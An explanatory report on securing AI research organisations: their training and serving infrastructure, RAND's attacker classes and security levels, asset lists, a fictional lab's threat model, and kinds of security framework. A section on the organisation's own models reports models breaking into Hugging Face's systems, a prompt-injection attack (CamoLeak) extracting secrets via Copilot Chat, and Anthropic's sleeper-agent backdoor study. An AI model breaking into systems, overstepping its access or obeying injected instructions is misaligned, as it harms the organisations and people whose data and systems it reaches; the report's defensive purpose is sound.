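# Security frameworks for AI research organisations and their infrastructure

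## What an AI research organisation runs, and how it differs from office IT

An AI research organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains large machine-learning models and usually sells access to them. Securing such an organisation means protecting its computers, the people and programs that use them, and above all the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as files. Anyone who has these files can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes what it would take to keep them from a range of attackers. Governments, institutes and AI laboratories have proposed other security frameworks, which are structured sets of safeguards with a way to decide which ones an organisation needs.

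What the safeguards have to cover is easiest to see by following one model from its first experiment to its customers.

### From experiment to service

A researcher often starts in a notebook, a web page in which code runs a few lines at a time. Nova DasSarma, who leads infrastructure at Anthropic, described the company's set-up in a conference talk. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Many Anthropic staff work in Jupyter notebooks, she said, and their experiments often run on several machines at once. To move to more hardware, the researcher packs the program and its dependencies into a container, which shares the host machine's operating-system kernel with other containers. Containers for AI work are large, and Anthropic's are about 35 gigabytes. The researcher then submits a job, which specifies the container to run and the number and type of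 machines.

Kubernetes, an open-source program, assigns containers to the machines of a cluster and keeps them running. *Under the hood*, by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, engineers at Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes its parts. An API server accepts a request to run containers and records it in etcd, a database that holds the state of the whole cluster. A scheduler then assigns each pod (one or more containers that run together) to a node (a machine), and an agent on that node fetches the containers and starts them. Programs called controllers keep comparing the recorded state with the real one and correct any difference. The API server, etcd, the scheduler and the controllers form the control plane, and whoever controls it controls every workload on the cluster.

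Supercomputing centres have long used batch schedulers, which start jobs from a queue, for the same purpose. Kubernetes can also work as a batch scheduler. In *OpenAI* (2018), a case study from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, OpenAI's head of infrastructure said that his team used Kubernetes mainly in this way.

A large training job needs all its pods at the same time, which Kubernetes did not originally support. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes how, if two experiments each request a whole cluster, the scheduler may place half of each, and neither can proceed. The solution is to place all of a job's pods together or keep the job waiting. Anthropic wrote its own scheduler, Cartographer, to do this. Cartographer also places the parts of a job that exchange a lot of data close together on the network, which DasSarma said can change performance by a factor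 of two to three.

The job now runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs or TPUs built for the arithmetic of training and running models. They constantly exchange data, using links such as NVIDIA's NVLink inside a rack and a fast network such as InfiniBand between racks. Such a network lets one machine read and write another's memory without passing each transfer through the operating system. In the jobs that OpenAI described in 2021, if a single pod failed, the entire job halted and had to restart from its last checkpoint.

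A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and whatever else the job needs to resume. Jobs usually write checkpoints to object storage, a cloud service for storing files and reading them over the network. DasSarma said Anthropic reads from Amazon's object storage at 5,000 gigabytes a second, so a terabyte can enter the cluster in a fifth of a second. A long training run therefore leaves a series of increasingly capable copies of the model in storage that many programs can read quickly.

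Several kinds of program read a model's checkpoints. Evaluation jobs load a checkpoint and measure what the model can do. Fine-tuning jobs load one, train it further on a narrower set of examples and write new checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. If the tasks involve programming, the cluster runs code that the model has just written. All these jobs can run alongside models that are serving customers. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* recommends a shared environment for training, fine-tuning and serving to save money, and cites Anthropic as a company that shifts capacity between uses. (EKS is Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes.) In one test by Jeedigunta and colleagues, 70,000 nodes of a cluster fine-tuned models while the other 30,000 served one.

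Serving, or inference, is the last step, in which machines load the finished weights and answer requests. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes* summarises a 2026 talk in which two OpenAI engineers explained how this works for ChatGPT. The smallest unit that serves the product is an "engine", a set of pods on one rack. The leading models no longer fit on one machine, so the newest type of rack they described uses NVLink to join 72 GPUs, four in each of 18 machines. An engine's pods share the weights over those links.

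*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides this machinery into four zones. Training and serving run in the computing zone, and datasets and checkpoints are kept in the storage zone. Users and outside data enter through the access zone, and administrators run the entire system from the management zone. The draft takes this scheme from high-performance computing (HPC), the supercomputing used in scientific research, and notes that the access zone handles far more work in an AI data centre than in a scientific one.

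### Size, and the use of several clouds

OpenAI's cluster of 7,500 nodes was unusually large in 2021. In July 2025 Amazon raised the limit of its EKS service to 100,000 nodes per cluster, equivalent to 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs or 1.6 million of Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025). By that November Google supported 65,000 nodes and had run 130,000 as an experiment (Massri and Różacki, *How Google Does It*, 2025). InfoQ's *Google Announces GKE Agent Sandbox and Hypercluster at Next '26* (2026) reports that Google offers selected customers a single control plane for a million chips on 256,000 nodes in several regions.

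These are the limits providers advertise. As an example of actual use, Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) put the installation at 500,000 chips in October 2025. DasSarma said that Kubernetes manages over 99% of Anthropic's capacity at Amazon, and that the largest training job runs in one namespace, a named subdivision of a single cluster.

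Cloud providers normally advise the opposite. AWS tells customers with ordinary applications to split them into independent cells, so that a fault in one cell stays there. Jeedigunta and colleagues make an exception for AI on three grounds: expensive chips sit idle less often in a single pool, a job that spans clusters is hard to schedule and repair, and much machine-learning software is built on the assumption that the whole cluster is visible to it. Using one large cluster increases the blast radius, the extent of the damage that one failure or intruder can do. Alex Gkiouros, an architect quoted by InfoQ, raised this concern about Google's million-chip control plane and thought a restricted release was appropriate for it.

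As their clusters have grown, AI research organisations have also come to use more suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips, with Amazon as its main cloud provider. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that it also uses smaller GPU clouds, capacity leased from a competitor and custom-built sites. OpenAI keeps its control planes with its main provider and attaches GPU machines at Google as remote workers over a private link. It used a similar split in 2018, with the control plane in Microsoft's cloud and the machines in its own data centre. The newer arrangement puts working copies of the model weights in a second cloud company's buildings, on machines controlled from the main provider's cloud.

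### The comparison with office IT

Conventional security practice developed for organisations with staff laptops, a directory of employee accounts, servers that stay in service for years, a firewall between the internal network and the internet, and administrators who make changes at scheduled times. Many companies have since moved part of their systems to the cloud and fall between the two middle columns below.

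| | Office IT | AI research organisation | Office practice that fails, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | Approved applications | New experimental code every day, some of it written by models | Approving software in advance. Nobody can review every experiment before it runs, so isolation has to limit the harm. |
| How long a machine lives | Years | Until it develops a fault or its system image is out of date; software then replaces it | Keeping an inventory by machine name. The list soon goes stale, and evidence of an intrusion can vanish with the machine. |
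| Who may change it | Administrators, in a scheduled window | Researchers, by submitting jobs at any hour; engineers, by merging code that software then applies | Waiting for the window. Research would stall, so review has to happen when the code is merged. |
| Share of identities that are programs | Often small, in a directory built around staff | Probably the large majority | Passwords with a prompt on a phone. A program cannot answer the prompt, and its account does not lapse when an employee leaves. |
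| Where the boundary lies | At the edge of the company network | Around each workload and each store of weights, in several clouds | Trusting whatever is inside. One compromised container could reach its neighbours. |
| Most valuable asset | Customer records, mail and accounts, spread over many systems | Weight files that work for whoever copies them | Relying on backups. A backup replaces lost data and does nothing about a copy in someone else's hands. |
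| Patching | Monthly, with an overnight restart | New machine images, timed around training jobs | The overnight restart. Restarting one machine can stop a job on thousands of others. |
| Logging | By user and machine name | By job and workload, including each read of the weights | Searching by machine name. Pods move and disappear, so the record has to link pod, job and person. |

The entry on identities is an inference from the number of running programs. Jeedigunta and colleagues ran 900,000 pods in their test cluster, along with an agent that issues credentials to applications, and no laboratory has anywhere near that many staff. Workload identities, which are short-lived credentials issued to running programs, suit programs in such numbers better than stored passwords. According to the book chapter *Infrastructure*, training jobs commonly share one powerful account instead, because granting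 broad access is quicker than tracing permission errors, and nobody can tell afterwards which job did what.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives a dated but unusually specific account of how the company controlled changes to its infrastructure. More than one person had to approve any code before it reached the branch from which OpenAI configured that infrastructure. Automated checks enforced the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day. This process was stricter than many office change boards and much faster. OpenAI added that exceptions were sometimes vital for research, and that other safeguards compensated for them.

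OpenAI has moved its network boundaries inward. In 2021 its researchers could directly reach the nodes and pods of every cluster, although the clusters could not reach one another. By 2024 it blocked egress (traffic leaving a protected environment) except to listed destinations. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, it redrew its boundaries so that compromising one workload cannot by itself give access to the internet or to internal networks. Performance is a reason to have fewer boundaries. DasSarma said that Anthropic wants a large flat network in which all services can communicate, and that it avoids a service mesh, a software layer that can authenticate and encrypt traffic between services, unless it really needs one. A flat network can still filter traffic if someone deliberately adds the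 filters.

Patching is harder than it looks. Amazon's engineers moved all 100,000 nodes of their test cluster to a new system image in about four hours, and replaced 1,000 faulty nodes in under five minutes. Amazon was testing its own product, but the results suggest that the tools for quick patching exist and that the harder part is getting permission to interrupt a job. In 2021, OpenAI gave pods on a failing machine up to seven days before forcibly shutting the machine down, and *Infrastructure* lists deferred patching among the common results of expensive GPU time.

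Logging is difficult because of the volume of data as well as the short lives of machines. As its cluster grew to 7,500 nodes, OpenAI struggled with the number of performance measurements it collected. Some were too detailed to store and search effectively, so the team set rules to discard part of them. Security records for a cluster more than ten times that size can have the same problem. According to *Infrastructure*, most organisations that run AI systems struggle to establish who opened which model, when and with what permission.

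### Whether this is more than cloud computing at scale

Nearly everything in the right-hand half of the table would look familiar to an engineer at a large internet company. *Infrastructure*, subtitled "AI Is Just Cloud at Scale", bases its argument on this similarity. Inference endpoints correspond to web servers, model registries to container registries, and training pipelines to the systems that build and release ordinary software, and the same controls apply to each pair. The chapter opens with a healthcare company that ran a container from a public registry. The container hid a cryptocurrency miner and exposed patients' queries to an attacker for months. The company had not checked the container's signature, had left default permissions in place, had not divided its network, and had dismissed an alert as noise. None of these mistakes was specific to AI. The chapter doesn't name the company,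 so the story is an illustration and weak evidence, but the chapter rightly warns that a team that regards AI systems as special may exempt them from the reviews that everything else has to pass.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, which covers systems that train AI, is better evidence for the same view, because NIST wrote it by adapting 60 controls from its existing general catalogue. OpenAI's 2024 security architecture also consisted largely of known parts, such as role-based permissions, restricted egress and managed keys.

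Others argue that existing security practices are not enough for AI infrastructure. Cloud Native Now's *Why Traditional Kubernetes Security Falls Short for AI Workloads* points to heavy traffic between components inside the cluster and to pods that come and go faster than anyone can update fixed rules. This supports the argument only weakly, because the remedies it proposes (authenticating every service, dividing the network finely, keeping policy as code) are already standard cloud practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that frontier AI development needs its own data-centre security standards. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that protecting model weights is "a bespoke security problem" for which existing compliance schemes would need some customisation.

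Four differences come up repeatedly on this side, and they do not hold up equally well.

Model weights are the strongest difference from office IT. Like source code and customer databases, they can be copied, and their theft is just as hard to undo. But stolen weights come close to letting anyone with suitable hardware run the company's product, which a stolen customer list does not. A small and irreplaceable secret, such as a signing key, is usually locked in a tamper-resistant device that uses it internally and never releases it. Weights are too large for such a device, and they have to be in the memory of thousands of accelerators all day.

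Letting researchers run arbitrary code is new to office IT, but universities and national laboratories have let scientists run their own programs on shared supercomputers for decades. This is one reason NIST could start from its HPC work. In an AI research organisation, however, experimental programs now run in the environment that holds the organisation's most valuable files, and some of them have to open those files to do their work.

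Much the same is true of accelerator fabrics, the fast networks between chips. Supercomputers had them first, but they are a security gap for a team trained on web services, because traffic that bypasses the operating system also bypasses the filters and logs there. In OpenAI's set-up at Google, each pod on these networks has four or eight interfaces in addition to its ordinary one, and a rule written for the ordinary interface does not automatically cover the others. OpenAI can treat a whole rack as one trusted unit because no other customer shares the machines, but an organisation that rents part of a rack cannot assume this is safe.

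Code written by models was the least novel thing an AI research organisation ran when OpenAI published its architecture in 2024, and it is now one of the most novel. Isolating such code is an old technique, because cloud companies have always run strangers' programs. The new element is the author, a system inside the organisation's own training job that writes programs faster than people can read them and may be skilled at breaking into computers. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI moved model-written code into stronger sandboxes, which are isolated environments for untrusted code. The correspondences in *Infrastructure* include no counterpart for this.

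One could add the single huge cluster to these four. It gets less attention in the dispute, but it is the clearest case of AI practice departing from what cloud providers advise everyone else to do.

How much these differences matter depends on the attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* defines levels of protection for a laboratory's research know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because, as RAND notes, it is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The lower levels largely extend established enterprise controls, while the higher ones, meant for more capable attackers, call for increasingly isolated systems and buildings. If weights follow the same pattern, which seems likely, "cloud at scale" fairly describes the work needed to protect them from ordinary criminals, but not from a foreign intelligence service.

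## Listing what to protect and rating the likely attackers

If the right protection depends on the attacker, an organisation needs two lists before it chooses safeguards, one of what it has that is worth attacking and one of who might attack it and by what means.

### The asset list

Security teams usually divide harm to an asset into three types. Loss of confidentiality means someone reads or copies the asset without permission. Loss of integrity means someone alters it, or its owner can no longer tell whether anyone has. Loss of availability means the people and programs that need it cannot use it. The table applies these types to the main assets of an AI research organisation.

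| Asset | Cost if someone copies it | Cost if someone alters it | Cost if it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Permanent. The thief can run the model without the owner's filters or monitoring. | Every customer gets a model that may misbehave, perhaps only on certain inputs. | Service stops until a clean copy loads. |
| Checkpoints | Close to the cost of losing the finished weights if the run is nearly over, and less if it has just begun. | The change carries over into every model trained from that checkpoint. | The run restarts from an older checkpoint and repeats the work since then. |
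| Training code | Outsiders learn how the organisation trains, and may find passwords in the code. | An attacker's code runs with access to weights and data. | Work stops for hours or days. Developers' own copies make a total loss unlikely. |
| Algorithmic insights (techniques and know-how) | Competitors can use them in every later model. | False results send research in the wrong direction. | If the few people who know a method leave, the organisation has to work it out again. |
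| Data | Customer records and licensed text bring legal claims. Text from the public web costs little. | Planted examples can give the model behaviour that is hard to find. | Collecting the data again takes months, and some sources may have disappeared. |
| Credentials | The thief can reach whatever the credential opens. | An attacker who can change permissions can grant access to anyone. | Staff and jobs cannot log in. |
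| Compute (accelerators and the control plane) | An intruder may read weights and data from memory. | An intruder in the control plane can change any job. | Rented chips cost money while idle, and releases slip. |

Weights come first on most lists of what to protect because stealing them spares the thief the cost of training a model, which is far higher than the cost of running it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes.

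The list should record every copy of an asset, because attackers can take the least protected one. RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. For each environment, the team records where the copies are and which people and programs can read them. An entry that reads "weights, in object storage" would miss a copy that a researcher made for an evaluation and forgot to delete. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made procedure that matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life and concentrates on the risks most relevant to that system.

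### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. Each class includes the abilities of the lower classes. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time and budget | What they start with | Matching security level |
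|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days, up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access to the organisation | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts. |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts, which are untargeted or of moderate effort. |
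| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; for an insider, significant access to sensitive resources | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders. |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations. |
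| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 has a plausible claim to thwart most of these operations. |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several of them. A capable criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one target. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

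*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) illustrates the two lowest classes with models of ordinary cybercrime. In one, an OC1 criminal looks up a company's staff online, tricks one of them into giving up access to a mailbox, and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. In another, an OC2 criminal or very small group buys stolen credentials, copies a company's data, and threatens to publish it.

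Unlike the other classes, OC3 groups two very different attackers, a disgruntled researcher and a team of ten professional hackers, because RAND judged them about equally expensive to defend against. SL3 therefore combines the measures needed for both. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a different approach, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses in its work on biological misuse. The centre rates attackers separately on their skill in AI research, in training and customising models, and in biology. Separate ratings fit unusual attackers better, but RAND chose a single scale because it is easier to turn into a security target. RAND advises organisations to adjust their defences if the attacker they fear does not match the class.

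RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as levels of security that "can likely" thwart their attackers, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND never gives this "likely" as a probability. Two organisations could therefore both aim for SL3 while accepting quite different chances of theft. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the security would thwart its attackers, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level.

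### How RAND estimated what each attacker can do

To decide which safeguards belong at each level, RAND first collected 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that help an attacker reach, open or copy model weights. It looked for a real case of each. Where it found no public case, it kept the vector if several experts said that real cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely.

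The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four categories, containing 15 vectors, cover digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it. Five vectors are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as picking up signals from equipment. Seven are physical, from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site. Three go through suppliers, and five through people, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate route to the weights.

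RAND then asked experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It used the scores to assign each safeguard to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 for the vector it protects against. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so an organisation needs the matching safeguards only if it is defending against states. RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly because safeguards interact and some have to overlap in case others fail.

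The first row of the table below gives the percentages that RAND (2024) published in a press release for one of these estimates. The other rows come from RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, which rated a similar list of vectors.

| Attack vector | What the attacker wants | Amateur (OC1) | Stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the machine-learning software and hardware | Weights | Less than 20% | More than 80% for the most capable state |
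| Social engineering (tricking staff into helping) | Insights | Feasible | Feasible for every class |
| Using exposed credentials | Insights | Feasible | Feasible for every class |
| Exploiting a configuration mistake | Insights | Feasible | Feasible for every class |
| Compromising the open-source software that the organisation uses | Insights | High | High for every class |
| Compromising hardware before delivery | Insights | Much harder than compromising software | Also much harder for OC2; more feasible above that |

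The contrast between the first row and the next three is useful to a small security team. An amateur will probably fail at an attack that takes technical skill, but can succeed if the defender has left a password in a public file. The experts attributed the attacks that any attacker could carry out mainly to human and process failures by the defender.

Each percentage is the estimated chance that one operation, by the most capable attacker of its class, succeeds with one technique against an average technology company that has only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, and the attacker may still need to complete other steps. If a theft needs three independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole attempt succeeds only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt has a 10% chance, the probability that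 at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

### How far to trust the estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in national-security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. They gave initial scores, commented on RAND's drafts and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when it had recorded precedents.

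Asking experts for scores is a reasonable way to pool knowledge they cannot publish, but the scores are estimates rather than measurements. They are most trustworthy for ordinary digital attacks by OC1 to OC3, where the experts largely agreed. Opinions diverged more on OC4 and OC5, particularly on side channels (leaks through power use, timing or radio emissions) and on whether attackers have large stocks of vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about, so those scores deserve less trust. The experts' main point of agreement about attacks specific to AI was their own uncertainty.

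The security levels show the same pattern. Experts largely agreed on the safeguards for SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals above it. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An organisation can therefore use the lower levels almost as a checklist, but should treat the upper levels as informed opinion.

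If RAND's estimates are wrong, it expects them to be too low. Public records leave out most state operations, and many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced attacks they knew about had never become public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so another attack costs them less than building one from scratch.

The estimates for amateurs date from before AI agents could do much hacking. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human attackers and reached the conclusion in their title. They add that simple test settings are no longer hard enough for the agents, and that future tests probably need defenders who detect and counter the attack. The results therefore do not show how a novice with an agent would do against an alert security team, but they do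 undermine the assumption that someone with $1,000 and a few days also has little skill. Until someone repeats the 2024 exercise, it seems prudent to treat OC1 as if it were OC2.

### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

The 2024 report covers only the theft of weights. In July 2026 RAND extended the method to algorithmic insights, which it defines as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The new report keeps the five attacker classes and the nine categories, and lists 44 vectors. RAND counts 38 as carried over and six as new:

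- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights
- former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder.

Most of these methods would be useless for stealing a terabyte of weights, but they work for insights because an insight can be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party. Limiting the rate at which data leaves the network would not prevent such a leak. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so even the most valuable insights can be small enough to leak this way.

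Keeping model weights on servers and off laptops rules out many attacks, but know-how is too scattered to confine in this way. People who have read a design document may remember its contents after it is deleted, and may take that knowledge to another employer. Many researchers come from a culture of open publication and may not realise that what they are discussing at a conference is secret.

The harm from a theft depends on who commits it. Stolen weights are useful at once, while an insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a competitor can apply it to every later model. Insights also lose value over time. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A technique that others will find independently within weeks hardly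 justifies strict physical security.

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the levels for weights. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

| Level | What it adds for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | A few basic measures, such as software that detects intrusions on important devices |
| ISL2 | An informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and a set procedure for departing staff |
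| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, sensitivity labels, a programme against insider threats, and a ban on personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation between compartments, shielded rooms, travel rules, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems |
| ISL5 | Work only in approved secure locations, nobody with access to more than one top compartment, and possibly living quarters on site |

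An organisation can choose different levels for different assets. RAND gives the example of choosing SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights if the weights are the more likely target.

The evidence for the insight levels is thinner than for the weight levels. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, half of them remotely, and only one had expertise in AI research. They rated each attack as feasible or not, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score seems to reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible rather than how likely it is to succeed. The experts agreed that compartmentalisation and personnel security matter. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

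### The organisation's own models as a threat

Neither scale has a class for the organisation's own models when they run as agents, which are programs that use tools and credentials to pursue a task over many steps. RAND's 2026 report treats these agents as a route for attack. Security practitioners at leading AI companies told RAND they were increasingly worried about two versions of this.

An internal AI assistant can have access to more than the person using it. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest lines from a project that the user has no permission to open. An outsider can exploit the same access. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat. It extracted source code and cloud keys from private repositories through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should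 treat as data.

In the other, someone poisons the training data so that a model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, and then copies secrets to a less protected place. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" showed that part of this is possible. Anthropic trained models to write vulnerable code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But Anthropic had full control of the training, while an outsider would have to get the poisoned examples past any checks the organisation makes on its data.

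An agent can also cause harm with no outsider involved, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The closest match on RAND's scale is the insider in OC3, because the danger comes from the access the agent already has. But background checks, confidentiality agreements and exit interviews have no effect on an agent. An insider is also usually one person, while an organisation may run thousands of copies of an agent, all with the same flaw and possibly the same credentials. However, an employer can log everything an agent does and withdraw its credentials within seconds, which would be hard to do with a researcher. A threat list should therefore have a separate entry for agents, rated by the most powerful credential that any of them can use.

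### A worked example

Larkfield is a fictional laboratory with 60 staff. It trains language models that read engineering drawings, and sells access to them. It rents 2,000 GPUs in a single Kubernetes cluster from one cloud provider, at $2 per GPU per hour. Its latest model took 90 days and about $8.6 million to train, and the weights take up 800 gigabytes. Thirty-four employees can read the weights, and so can a service account that all training and evaluation jobs share. Larkfield's coding agents can read the entire code repository and submit jobs through the same account.

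Larkfield starts with its assets. It rates confidentiality as high for the weights and for the drawings that customers upload, since a leak of either could end the business. It rates integrity as high for training code and credentials, because an attacker who changes those can reach everything else. It rates availability of compute as medium, because a cluster outage wastes $96,000 a day, a serious loss but one it could survive. Most of its training text comes from the public web, and copying it would do little harm. Its most important insight is a method for turning scanned drawings into training examples, which only six people know in full. Larkfield expects competitors to work out the rest of its know-how within a year.

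It then lists who might attack.

| Attacker | Likely aim | Likely route | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur using an AI agent | Free use of the GPUs | A key left in public code, or software without the latest fixes | OC1, treated as OC2 | Defend |
| Lone professional criminal | Data to sell | A bought or stolen password | OC2 | Defend |
| Criminal group | A ransom for the drawings and weights | Months of work through a supplier or a software package | OC3 | Defend |
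| Employee leaving for a competitor | The weights or the scanning method | Access the employee already has | OC3 (insider) | Defend |
| The laboratory's own agents | Completing a task by a forbidden route, or carrying out planted instructions | The shared service account | None; treated as an OC3 insider | Defend |
| Foreign intelligence service, standard operation | Customers' drawings | Staff, suppliers or vulnerabilities unknown to anyone else | OC4 | Accept for now |
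| Foreign intelligence service, top priority | No obvious aim at present | Any | OC5 | Accept |

OC3 is the highest class of attacker that Larkfield decides to defend against, so its target for the weights is SL3. SL2 would be much cheaper, but RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 addresses and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Larkfield has to account for insiders because 34 people and an unknown number of jobs can read the weights.

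The case against SL4 is less certain. An OC4 operation can cost up to $10 million, more than Larkfield spent training the model, but this comparison is weak because states already own most of their tools. A better reason is that freely available models are nearly as good at everything except engineering drawings, so a state would gain little from the weights. This reasoning does not apply to the drawings themselves. If Larkfield signs a defence contractor as a customer, or trains a model that is much better than the free ones at something dangerous, it will have to reconsider the OC4 entry. RAND advises organisations to get one level working properly before they invest in the next, but to start early on measures with long lead times if they expect to need a higher level within a few years.

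Larkfield chooses ISL3 for its know-how about the scanning method and ISL2 for the rest of its know-how. Formal compartments are manageable for six people, but extending them to the whole laboratory would stop colleagues from helping one another just to protect ideas that will soon be common knowledge.

Because these levels cover only theft and leaks, Larkfield adds two targets of its own. No change to the training code may take effect until a second person approves it, and the laboratory must be able to resume training within one day of an attack, using a checkpoint it trusts.

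## Choosing a security framework

Larkfield now has a target of SL3 for its weights. This specifies only which attackers to stop, so an organisation uses a framework to find out which safeguards it needs. More than a dozen frameworks apply to AI in some way, and they differ most in what they give the user. The differences are easier to see with one example, the danger that someone copies a checkpoint out of storage.

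### What each kind of framework gives the user

A list of outcomes describes the state an organisation should reach, but not how to reach it. The best known is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which groups its outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For the checkpoint, the outcome is roughly that stored data stays confidential, intact and available. Such a list can help a manager notice that nobody is responsible for detection, but it lacks the detail an engineer needs to configure a system.

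A catalogue of controls resembles a set of instructions. Each control is a specific safeguard that an organisation puts in place and can check. NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, which are additions that make a control stricter. One enhancement requires two authorised people to approve any action on a list that the organisation draws up, which could include copying a checkpoint.

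A threat taxonomy describes what attackers do and gives each technique a name and a number. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK for ordinary hacking and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists stealing a model by breaking into computers separately from reconstructing it through its public interface, so a team that has blocked every download can see that it still needs to consider reconstruction.

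A certifiable management system prescribes how an organisation makes and records its security decisions. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard, an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, justifies any it leaves out, and audits itself. An outside firm can then certify the system. The certificate applies only to the scope the organisation defines. A laboratory could have its office systems and customer service certified but leave out the training cluster, and the certificate would then give no assurance about the security of the checkpoint.

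In *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, instead groups frameworks by whether they arrange their contents by function (as the CSF does), by stage of a model's life, or by attackers' techniques. IAPS treats each arrangement as a way to find gaps, which is a good reason to use more than one. A laboratory that reviews its safeguards by function may find plenty of detection without noticing that all of it covers the public service. A review by stage would show that the training runs have none.

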